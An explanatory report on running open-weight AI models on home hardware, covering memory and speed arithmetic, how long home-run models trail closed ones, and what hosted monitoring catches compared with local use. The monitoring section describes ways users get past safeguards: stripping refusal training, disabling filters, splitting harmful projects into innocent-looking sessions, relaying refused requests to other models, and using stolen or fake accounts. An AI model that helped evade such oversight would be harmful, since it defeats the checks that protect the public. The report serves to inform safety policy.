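# Capable AI models on consumer hardware: misuse risk, monitoring and control

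## What running a model at home requires

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download. When people run one on their own computer, no company sees their requests or can withdraw the model later. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are hosted models, which stay on servers that users reach through an app or a programming interface. Alibaba, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai have published open-weight models, in sizes from a few gigabytes to well over a thousand. Only some of these fit on hardware that private individuals buy. The limit depends on how much memory the machine has and how fast it can read that memory.

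### Weights, tokens and licences

A language model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are numbers learned in training. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. When someone sends a request, the computer splits the text into tokens, carries out the multiplications in each of the model's layers, and calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. It adds a high-scoring token to the text, then repeats the process for the next one. Using a finished model this way is called inference. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 64 layers and a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens for Qwen3.8-27B, a model from August 2026 with 27 billion weights. Training a model of any size takes a data centre. Inference takes far less computing power, so people can run models at home that they could never have trained there.

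Changing a finished model also costs less than training a new one. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples to change the model's behaviour. Z.ai made GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, solely by fine-tuning its predecessor GLM-5.2, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). Z.ai did this on an industrial scale, but free desktop programs can also fine-tune small models. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It can transfer part of a large model's ability to a small one that needs less memory.

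Press reports often call downloadable models "open source", which implies more than "open-weight". Open-source software comes with the code that others need to rebuild and change it. An equivalent model would come with its training code, information about its training data, and a licence without special conditions. Z.ai has not disclosed GLM-5.3's training data, and LM Studio's *GLM-5.3* notes that the model has its own licence. Moonshot AI also wrote its own licence, the *Kimi K3 License* (2026), for its largest model. Meta released its 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence, but Engadget still put "open source" in quotation marks in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*. The distinction makes little practical difference to someone with the file on a home computer, because the weights alone are enough to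 run the model.

### Memory

The whole model has to fit in memory to run at a useful speed. The requirement follows from simple arithmetic:

memory in GB = (billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8) + working memory for the conversation

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, the 27 billion weights of Qwen3.8-27B take up 54 GB (27 × 16 ÷ 8), more than any gaming card holds. At 4 bits each, they take up 13.5 GB. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists 753 billion parameters for GLM-5.3, which take up about 377 GB at 4 bits. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 1,400 GB at the same precision.

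Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantising to 4 bits rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels. Small blocks of weights share a scaling factor, which keeps the rounding errors in proportion to the weights. A "4-bit" file is larger than four bits per weight would imply, because it also stores these factors and its makers keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. *Qwen3.8*, a guide by Unsloth, which makes software for compressing and running models, puts the memory need of the 27-billion-parameter model at 17 to 19 GB for 4 bits, 31 GB for 8 bits and 56 GB for the original. The guide also lists Nvidia's RTX 5080 gaming card as sufficient for the 4-bit version. That looks like a mistake, since TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5090 and 5080 Founders Edition GPUs with MSRP prices* (2026)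 confirms that the card has 16 GB. The card's owner would have to use a 3-bit version or let part of the model spill into slower memory.

As a model is compressed further, its quality falls slowly at first and then quickly. One measure is how often the compressed model and the original have the same most likely next token. Atomic Chat, which makes a program for running local models, reports 92.4% agreement for its own 13.8 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B and 76.3% for its smallest. It found no meaningful differences between files above 25 GB and a fast decline below 10 GB. The company was recommending its own file, but Unsloth's figure of 82.5% for a 9 GB version is consistent with these results. These percentages measure closeness to the original rather than ability, since a different token isn't necessarily worse. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing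 site Hugging Face, estimates that 4-bit storage typically lowers a model's score by one to three points on a composite index of ability, on which good laptop models then scored around 40.

Working memory grows with the length of the conversation, because the computer stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recalculating them. According to Qwen's specifications, 16 of the model's 64 layers store two sets of 4 × 256 numbers per token, and the other 48 keep a summary of fixed size. At two bytes per number, the 16 layers need 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token. A conversation of 32,000 tokens therefore takes about 2 GB. The model's maximum of 262,144 tokens would take about 17 GB, the same amount as the 4-bit weights.

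A machine also has less free memory than its listed total. Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, tested three of Google's Gemma 4 models on a laptop with 36 GB of memory. By the end of his tests, other programs had left 6 to 11 GB free, and the 10 GB models no longer ran reliably alongside his other work.

### Speed

To write one token, the computer has to read every weight that the calculation uses. Reading takes longer than the multiplication itself, so the memory's bandwidth (the amount of data it delivers per second) sets a ceiling:

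tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Nvidia lists the memory bandwidth of the RTX 5090, its top gaming card, as 1,792 GB per second. Qwen3.8-27B takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits, so its maximum speed on that card is 1,792 ÷ 13.5, or about 133 tokens per second. Apple's M5 Max laptop chip reads 614 GB per second, which gives about 45 tokens per second. The ordinary memory of an older desktop PC, at around 60 GB per second, would allow four or five. Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* puts comfortable reading speed at five to ten tokens per second, so the slowest of these machines is just about usable for chat but much less so for long tasks. For those, Qwen recommends leaving room for up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning, which would take 44 minutes to write even at 100 tokens per second.

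Measurements support the rule. Engadget cites tests in which the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia workstation, generated 38 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model and 4.42 with a 70-billion-parameter one, a slowdown almost exactly in proportion to model size. If both models were the usual 4-bit files of 4.9 and 43 GB, the machine was reading 186 and 190 GB per second, respectively.

Mixture-of-experts models run faster than other models of the same size because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Most of each layer consists of separate blocks, called "experts", and a small router selects a few of them each time. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts at a time, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). All the experts still have to be in memory, because the router may select different ones for the next token. In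 *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, Couch (2026) measured 53 tokens per second on a 48 GB laptop with a Gemma 4 model that has 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion per token. He judged that a model of similar size that used all its parameters would fit on the same laptop but run far too slowly for interactive work.

Very sparse models run well below the speed ceiling set by memory bandwidth. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion parameters per token, or roughly 1.8 GB, which would allow almost 1,000 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, but Engadget reports 205 in practice. With so little data to read for each token, other parts of the calculation take up most of the time.

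### Machines, prices and models

Open-weight models run on phones, gaming PCs, large-memory workstations and servers. The graphics card prices below come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. They are US prices from around the start of September 2026 and exclude the rest of the PC.

| Machine | Memory | Price | A model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
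| Phone (iPhone 15 Pro or newer) | 8 GB | $999 at launch in 2023 | Gemma 4 E2B, from 4.6 GB |
| Gaming card, RTX 5060 Ti or RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $761 or $1,549 | Qwen3.8-27B at 3 bits, 13 to 16 GB |
| Gaming card, RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $4,999 | Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, 17 to 19 GB |
| Large-memory workstation, DGX Spark | 128 GB | $3,999 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at about 1 bit, 75 GB |
| Server with 16 Nvidia H200 cards | 2,256 GB | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Kimi K3, about 1,400 GB |

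The phone recommendation and the Gemma file size come from Quick Online Tips' *How to Run AI Locally on Your PC, Mac or Phone* (2026). On an ordinary laptop with 16 GB, which falls between the phone and the gaming cards, Lasn would run Gemma 4 E4B, a model of about 7 to 10 GB. Muse Glimmer suits hardware like the RTX 5090. The Daily Jagran's *Meta Launches Muse Glimmer AI Model For Local Agent Workflows* gives its size as over 55 GB at full precision and under 20 GB at 4 bits, which is small enough for machines with 24 or 32 GB.

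The workstation costs less than the top gaming card and has four times the memory, but it reads that memory far more slowly. It therefore suits mixture-of-experts models. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* recommends the model of the same name for the DGX Spark and for Macs with large memories. Apple has sold laptops with up to 128 GB of memory since late 2023.

The RTX 5090 cost $1,999 at launch. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found in early November that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months, so the September figures are already too low. Higher prices make new cards harder to buy but don't affect people who already own one.

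An open-weight model may therefore still be too large to run at home. GLM-5.3 would need 188 GB even at 2 bits per weight, more than the workstation holds. LM Studio, a program mainly for running models on the user's own computer, offers GLM-5.3 as a cloud service. Kimi K3 is even harder to run at home. Moonshot AI trained it for 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward and publishes it in that form, so the 1.4 TB figure already includes the easy reduction in size. i-SCOOP reports that the company recommends 64 or more accelerators (the specialised processors in AI servers), although *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes a working installation on 16.

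A model that does not fit in memory can still run, though slowly, if the computer fetches weights from its drive as it needs them. t3n's *KI-Schwergewicht auf dem Laptop* (2026) describes a developer who ran GLM-5.2 on an ordinary laptop as a proof of concept. GLM-5.2 has the same base model as GLM-5.3, which uses 40 billion parameters per token, or 20 GB at 4 bits. A fast laptop drive reads about 7 GB per second, so by the speed rule each token would take nearly three seconds and a one-page answer about half an hour. Heavier compression and keeping frequently used experts in memory would shorten these times. A patient user with a single question might accept the wait, but a task that takes hundreds of thousands of tokens would run for days.

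### Why people run models locally

The common programs are Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and llama.cpp on computers, and Google AI Edge Gallery and PocketPal AI on phones. They require little from the user. In *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, a Windows Central reviewer had Qwen3.8-27B running on a new high-end laptop in about five minutes.

Most guides give privacy as the first reason to run a model locally. The Indian Express' *How to run an LLM locally on your laptop for free* lists personal notes, company documents and research data as things people prefer not to send to a third party. A local model also works without an internet connection, and Couch found his good enough for a flight of a couple of hours.

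Running a model at home saves money mainly for people who bought the machine for something else, such as games. A downloaded model has no subscription or usage fee, and Couch notes that heavy users of the best hosted models can easily spend over $100 a day. But Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for hosted GLM-5.3, so the price of one RTX 5090 buys about 1.1 billion tokens from a much larger model. The card would need more than three months to generate that many with Qwen3.8-27B, even running nonstop at its theoretical maximum speed. Servers can generate more tokens in total because they can read the weights once and use them for many customers. In Unsloth's measurements, the uncompressed Qwen model generated 90 tokens per second for a single user and about 3,050 per second in total for 64 simultaneous users.

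The last reason is permanence. A provider can update or retire a hosted model, but a local model, as Quick Online Tips puts it, "doesn't change under you". A developer who discovers a problem after release can publish a corrected version but cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded, whatever they use them for.

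## How far home-run models trail the most capable ones

The best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are closed, meaning their developers do not publish the weights. Open-weight models reach the same results later, and the delay depends on which open-weight models are counted. The open-weight lag is the time until an open-weight model of any size, including those that need a server, matches a result by the best closed model. The home lag is the time until an open-weight model that fits on one gaming graphics card matches it. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the open-weight lag at three to ten months and the home lag at about five to twelve. Both lags look shortest on tests that developers can prepare for.

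### From closed models to open-weight models

Researchers estimate these lags with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026, it put the average for the year so far at four months and 8 points.

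Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI eight and a half months. Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag is shorter mostly because of how it decides that one model has caught up with another. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and the open-weight model only had to score higher in 5% of them. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

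For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier with 153.5. But both scores have a margin of error of several points, so under the more lenient rule, Kimi K2.6 may count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, or even with later closed models.

Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public. In a comparison of results on 17 benchmarks, the first open-weight model to reach a given score came roughly four to six months after the first closed model on public benchmarks, and eight to ten months after on private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores.

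Results in particular fields fall between the two. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 result showing a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and another showing a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it moves in cycles, growing when a closed developer finds a new way to train models and shrinking as others work out the method. By their count, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They then took 4.8 and 6 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, when models had become good at working as agents. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time halves with each cycle, but three cycles are little evidence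 of a trend. Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolates the shrinking gap to zero. Epoch's average for the lag has instead risen slightly.

### From closed models to one gaming card

Epoch AI estimated the home lag in August 2025. It first calculated the largest model that fits in a graphics card's memory, assuming 0.54 bytes per weight for 4-bit files, about 7.1 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2.1 GB for other software. On these assumptions, a 24 GB RTX 4090 can hold about 27 billion weights ((24 − 9.2) ÷ 0.54). Epoch set the limit at 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090. It then drew one trend line through the record scores over time of open-weight models below these limits, and another through those of all models. The home lag is the average gap between the two lines in months.

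| Measure | What it tests | Home lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between competing answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch summarised these results as a lag of 6 to 12 months. Its calculation allowed for 8,000 tokens, which was too few even then because reasoning models could average 20,000 tokens per answer. At 20,000 tokens, the same calculation leaves room for only about 25 billion weights on an RTX 5090, although newer designs such as Qwen3.8-27B need much less memory for the conversation.

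Epoch had not published an update by late October 2026, but scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, allow a rough one. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39 on the company's index, the same as GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Gemma 4 31B just under eight months later, in April 2026. At that point, the best closed models scored 57, the best open-weight model scored 51, and the best open-weight model with fewer than 32 billion weights scored 42.

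Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B followed in August 2026. It came within one point of GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion weights, according to Willison (2026) in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months before it, according to yaroslavvb (2026) in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March, so a model for a gaming card reached roughly the same level about five and a half months later. The lag may be slightly longer, because an older closed model could already have scored one point less than GPT-5.4.

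These two results don't prove that the home lag has shrunk since 2025. Both measure the lag on or soon after the day a new small model came out, when it is shortest. The lag then grows until another small model sets a record, whereas Epoch's trend lines average over the whole cycle. Qwen3.8-27B also hadn't caught up with the best open-weight models. Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 on the index and trailed Kimi K3, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

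*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* follows progress on hardware that barely changed. Apple's top MacBook Pro had a maximum of 128 GB of memory throughout the period. For each date, the article picks the best open-weight model that fitted in that memory and wrote at least five tokens per second:

| Date | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
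| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The index can't support that claim, because it combines test results, and a score of 40 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. The March 2025 entry also breaks the article's own rule, since the better model from October 2024 would still have run. The upward trend is still clear. For owners of gaming cards, the May 2026 runner-up, Qwen3.6-27B, matters more than the winner because it scored 46 and took up only 15 GB at 4 bits.

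Index scores are comparable only within one version of the index. Qwen3.6-27B's score fell from 46 to 38 when Artificial Analysis moved to harder tests, according to the vendor Qubrid. The model's successor scored 52 on the harder version. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B (Low) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* uses an even later version and lists Qwen3.8-27B at 16 on its low reasoning setting, against a median of 8 for comparable models.

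### Why small models improve

Qwen3.8-27B scored 14 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B had about four months earlier on the same version of the index. Both models have the same number of weights, so the gain came from how Alibaba trained and used the newer one.

Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that a developer with a fixed training budget gets the best model by using about 20 tokens of text per weight. That calculation doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who wants a model to run cheaply, or on a small machine, does better to train fewer weights on more text. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, or 250 per weight. Epoch AI found that training data per active weight in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022, and that recent models use 20 times the Chinchilla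 ratio.

Distillation can raise a small model's scores within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on the outputs of its much larger R1 model. In Epoch AI's data, the resulting model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, against 47% for Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5-32B from four months earlier.

Longer reasoning improves a model's answers without changing its weights. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to calculate the next. Qubrid lists scores for Qwen3.8-27B of 35 without reasoning, 44 on the medium setting and 52 on the highest. The extra text takes time to generate, which matters more at home than in a data centre. The older Qwen3.5 27B scored five points higher with reasoning, but wrote 98 million tokens to complete the index instead of 25 million. At 100 tokens per second,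 that takes about eleven days instead of three.

On machines with more memory, mixture-of-experts models and heavier compression also helped. The biggest jump in the laptop series, from 14 to 33, came with gpt-oss-120B, which uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights per token. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion weights but fits in 81 GB because a volunteer stored its experts at about 2 bits per weight and the more sensitive parts at 8 bits.

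Smaller models have improved too. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks models on a newer scale, the Progress Index. In November 2026, K2 Horizon 7B, which has 7 billion weights and takes up about 3.5 GB at 4 bits, scored 263, and Gemma 4 31B scored 254.

### Where small models remain weak

Small models store fewer facts. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions by Artificial Analysis, deducts points for wrong answers, so a score below zero means more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5 scored −10, Qwen3.5 27B −42 and Gemma 4 31B −45, although the three were close on the overall index. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights scored −30, which suggests that size accounts for part of the difference. A model stores facts in its weights, and longer reasoning cannot recover a fact missing from them. A search tool can supply some of the missing facts,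 but only if the computer is online.

The record on tasks with many steps is mixed. On Artificial Analysis' index of agentic work, in which a model plans and uses tools, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 and GPT-5 on its medium setting scored 46. But home hardware slows down as such tasks grow long. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that recent MacBooks lose 30 to 50% of their speed beyond about 10,000 tokens.

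Small differences in reliability also add up over a long task, so two models can look similar on short questions and differ greatly on a job that runs unattended for hours. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 97% per step, the figure is 5%. Both figures apply only if mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, so a user who checks the work along the way will do better.

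### Whether the scores are real

Some of the apparent progress may come from tuning models to the tests. Epoch considers this more likely for small open-weight models, and expects home-run models to lag somewhat longer in real use than it estimates. Cloutier and colleagues explain that a developer can build training exercises that closely resemble a public benchmark's tasks. In their own tests, Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but they prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

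Epoch's figures support the objection. Home-run models lagged by 12.4 months on LM Arena and by 6 to 7.5 months on the other measures. LM Arena's users ask their own questions, so developers have no fixed list to train on. Its votes have other weaknesses, such as users' preference for certain styles of answer, although Epoch used scores that correct for style.

Tuning does not explain everything, though. Small models also improved faster on LM Arena, gaining 125 rating points per year while the best models overall gained 80. The newsletter Interconnects questions whether the Artificial Analysis index represents the true frontier, but predicts that open-weight models will stay close in coding, where training data is public and a computer can check the results. It is reasonable to add about four months to the estimated lag, because open-weight models in general trail by about that much more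 on private benchmarks than on public ones. For Qwen3.8-27B, that would raise the lag from five and a half months to nine or ten.

### When a new capability would reach home machines

The home lag is the open-weight lag plus the time developers need to fit the same ability into a smaller model. For GPT-5.4, the open-weight lag was 3.4 months, ending with the release of GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B followed two months later. That was sooner than Osman (2026) forecast in *The Desktop Frontier*. He expected it would be roughly 18 months before a single RTX 5090 could run a model in GLM-5.2's class, though he may have meant more than a matching index score.

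Suppose that a closed model performs some task for the first time on 1 December 2026. The same two steps then give a range of dates for its arrival on gaming cards:

| Case | Closed to open-weight | Server to gaming card | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 months | 2 months | 1 June 2027 |
| Middle | 7 months | 6 months | 1 January 2028 |
| Slow | 10 months | 9 months | 1 July 2028 |

For the first step, the fast case uses Epoch's average for 2026, the middle case uses its results in particular fields, and the slow case uses the upper figure for private benchmarks. For the second step, subtracting Epoch's three-month open-weight lag from its home lag of 6 to 12 months leaves three to nine months. The middle case uses the midpoint of that range and the slow case uses the top, while the fast case uses the two months from GLM-5.2 to Qwen3.8-27B. The slow case may count some benchmark tuning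 twice, since Epoch's 12-month figure comes from LM Arena.

All three dates assume that the task follows the general trend. Home-run models would probably take longer to manage a task that depends on many stored facts, and 40 billion weights might not be enough for it. A new training method could also lengthen the wait, as new methods did at the start of the cycles that Cloutier and colleagues describe. The average past lag understates the wait, because it leaves out closed-model results that no open-weight model has matched yet, however old they are.

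The calculation also starts on the day the public sees the capability, which may be long after the developer achieved it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If a company keeps a model to itself for longer, or limits who can use it, competitors have less chance to distil it. The open-weight lag would then grow even if other developers worked just as fast.

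The dates depend above all on someone publishing the weights. Meta released the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 but offered Muse Spark, its main model of spring 2026, only through an API. Alibaba has likewise kept some of its larger Qwen models closed. Few developers make strong models that run on gaming cards, and three of the top four entries in Artificial Analysis' November ranking are Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B at different reasoning settings. If Alibaba withheld the weights of that model's successor, home-run models would fall further behind until another developer published an equivalent or distilled one from a larger open-weight model.

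Owners of large-memory workstations may have a shorter wait than owners of gaming cards before they can run models as capable as today's best. Epoch expects that using slower or more heavily compressed models on a gaming card would shorten the wait only modestly.

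## What a hosting company can monitor and what is lost on a private computer

A company that hosts a model can check each request, store it, close the user's account and correct the model later. On a private computer, the user decides whether any of this happens. The only safeguard that comes with the model file is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and users can remove it. Hosted monitoring has large gaps, but companies have used it to uncover activity that no company would have seen if the model had run locally.

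### A harmful request on a hosted service

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write a program that steals saved passwords. Companies differ in the details of how they handle such requests, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains much of the process for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

Each request comes from an account, so the company has an email address, often a payment method, and an IP address that gives a rough location. Smaller AI systems called classifiers then sort requests into harmless and potentially harmful ones. When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the service notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. If the classifiers let the request through, Fable 5 may still refuse it, because Anthropic trained it to decline dangerous tasks. Classifiers also check the answer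 and can block it.

The company usually keeps conversations for some time afterwards, and its software and staff search them for patterns of misuse. A single question about browser passwords may come from a student of computer security, but fifty questions about hiding a program from antivirus software, sent from three accounts with the same payment card, are harder to explain. If reviewers decide that the user broke the rules, the company can close all three accounts. It can also retrain the classifier to block the same approach in future. Anthropic retrained its classifier in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

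The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this use of several layers "defence-in-depth". No single layer is reliable. The report found that skilled attackers with ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time. On a hosted service, however, the failed attempts remain in the log.

### The same request on a private computer

A local model can answer the same request without any contact with its developer. Most of the steps then either disappear or depend on the user:

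| Step | On a hosted service | On a private computer |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Links requests to a customer | Disappears |
| Input filter | The company runs it | Optional |
| Model's refusal training | Applies to every user | Remains until the user removes it |
| Output filter | The company runs it | Optional |
| Log | The company usually keeps it | Optional, on the user's own drive |
| Review | Software and staff search for patterns | Disappears |
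| Ban | Closes the account | Disappears |
| Later patch | Reaches every user | Optional |

Developers can publish filters alongside an open-weight model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such filters valuable but point out that anyone with the model can easily switch them off. These filters help people who want a safer system, such as parents or schools.

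Many programs for local models save conversations so the user can return to them. Police who seize the computer may find the password request there, unless the user has deleted or encrypted it. The log could help a prosecution, but nobody reads it in time to prevent the harm.

An organisation that runs a model for its staff can restore most of the missing steps. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint Microsoft and Nvidia paper that warns companies they may have to do this themselves, because the original provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". An employee using a local model on a work laptop may therefore be more closely supervised than a chatbot customer. On a home computer, only the user can set up monitoring of their own activity.

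### What Anthropic's monitoring found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed public account of what a host can see. It includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and all five lines of research could also serve peaceful purposes, such as vaccines or painkillers.

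In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how easily it spreads and how well it evades the immune system. They appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform sent their requests through servers in the United States and used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store the conversations. Its developers also built a way to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

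In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so all the exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical.

The classifiers stopped little of the work in the other three cases. One person used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because it concerned weakening a virus. Anthropic traced the account to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. The reseller's operators used the same relay servers as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The last two cases involved designing venoms and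 toxins by computer. Anthropic had built its biology classifier to keep novices away from known weapons of mass harm, but this was expert work on new compounds. One researcher told Claude to describe a toxin and viral proteins only vaguely in progress reports for a national research programme.

Account details and conversation content, which a developer of open-weight models does not have, were therefore at least as important as the filters. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

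Outsiders cannot check these findings, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Anthropic also competes with the developers of open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that hosted models are safer. But it also reported a failure of its own enforcement. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access to Claude within days of the bans, and the research continued.

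In a case from Mali in the same publication, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, which ended Claude's help with the design but did not affect the finished platform, because it runs on local models. Anthropic could describe the platform only because the consultant had used Claude to build it.

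### Where hosted monitoring fails

Classifiers block many harmless requests, partly by design. Anthropic sets them to stop requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, and calls this a "safety margin". A wide margin makes it harder to sneak a harmful request through, but it also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that sends about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. The update lets through more everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. If the new classifier still catches the dangerous requests, most of the earlier rerouting was probably unnecessary.

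Companies also ban people by mistake. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed (Anthropic, 2026). The error rate among all closed accounts could be higher or lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but some people with a good case don't appeal either.

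A user can also divide a harmful project into requests that look innocent. An Iranian group asked Claude for parts of a phishing operation as if they were ordinary web-design jobs. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the group spread the work over several smaller sessions. A group in Yemen used the same method to develop guidance software for rockets. To detect such a project, the company has to connect the sessions, which is harder if they come from different accounts and impossible for conversations it never stored.

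Some customers have legitimate reasons to refuse data storage, such as confidential medical or legal work. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible customers can use that model with zero data retention until a new system is ready that will keep the data in cloud storage the customer controls.

Stolen accounts make it harder to identify the user, because requests made with a stolen key appear to come from its owner. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole access keys for AI services from a company's software suppliers, then used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Other users create accounts in bulk. In a campaign to distil Claude, operators whom Anthropic links to Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and switched to a second set when Anthropic banned the first. Because one group can hold thousands of accounts,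 the number of bans is a poor guide to the number of offenders. There were almost eight times as many bans in early 2026 as the 1.45 million that Anthropic (2026) reported for the previous six months, but more fake accounts or better detection could explain much of the rise.

A determined user can get past a host's controls, but doing so takes money, time and some skill, and each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice. Someone running a model locally does not need to make that effort.

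### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

Companies that host open-weight models can still monitor how customers use them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks run these models for customers. These companies can require accounts, filter requests, keep logs and ban people, just as Anthropic can, but each decides whether to do so. A customer banned by one host can move to another that offers the same model, whereas Claude users are subject to Anthropic's rules even when they reach the model through a reseller.

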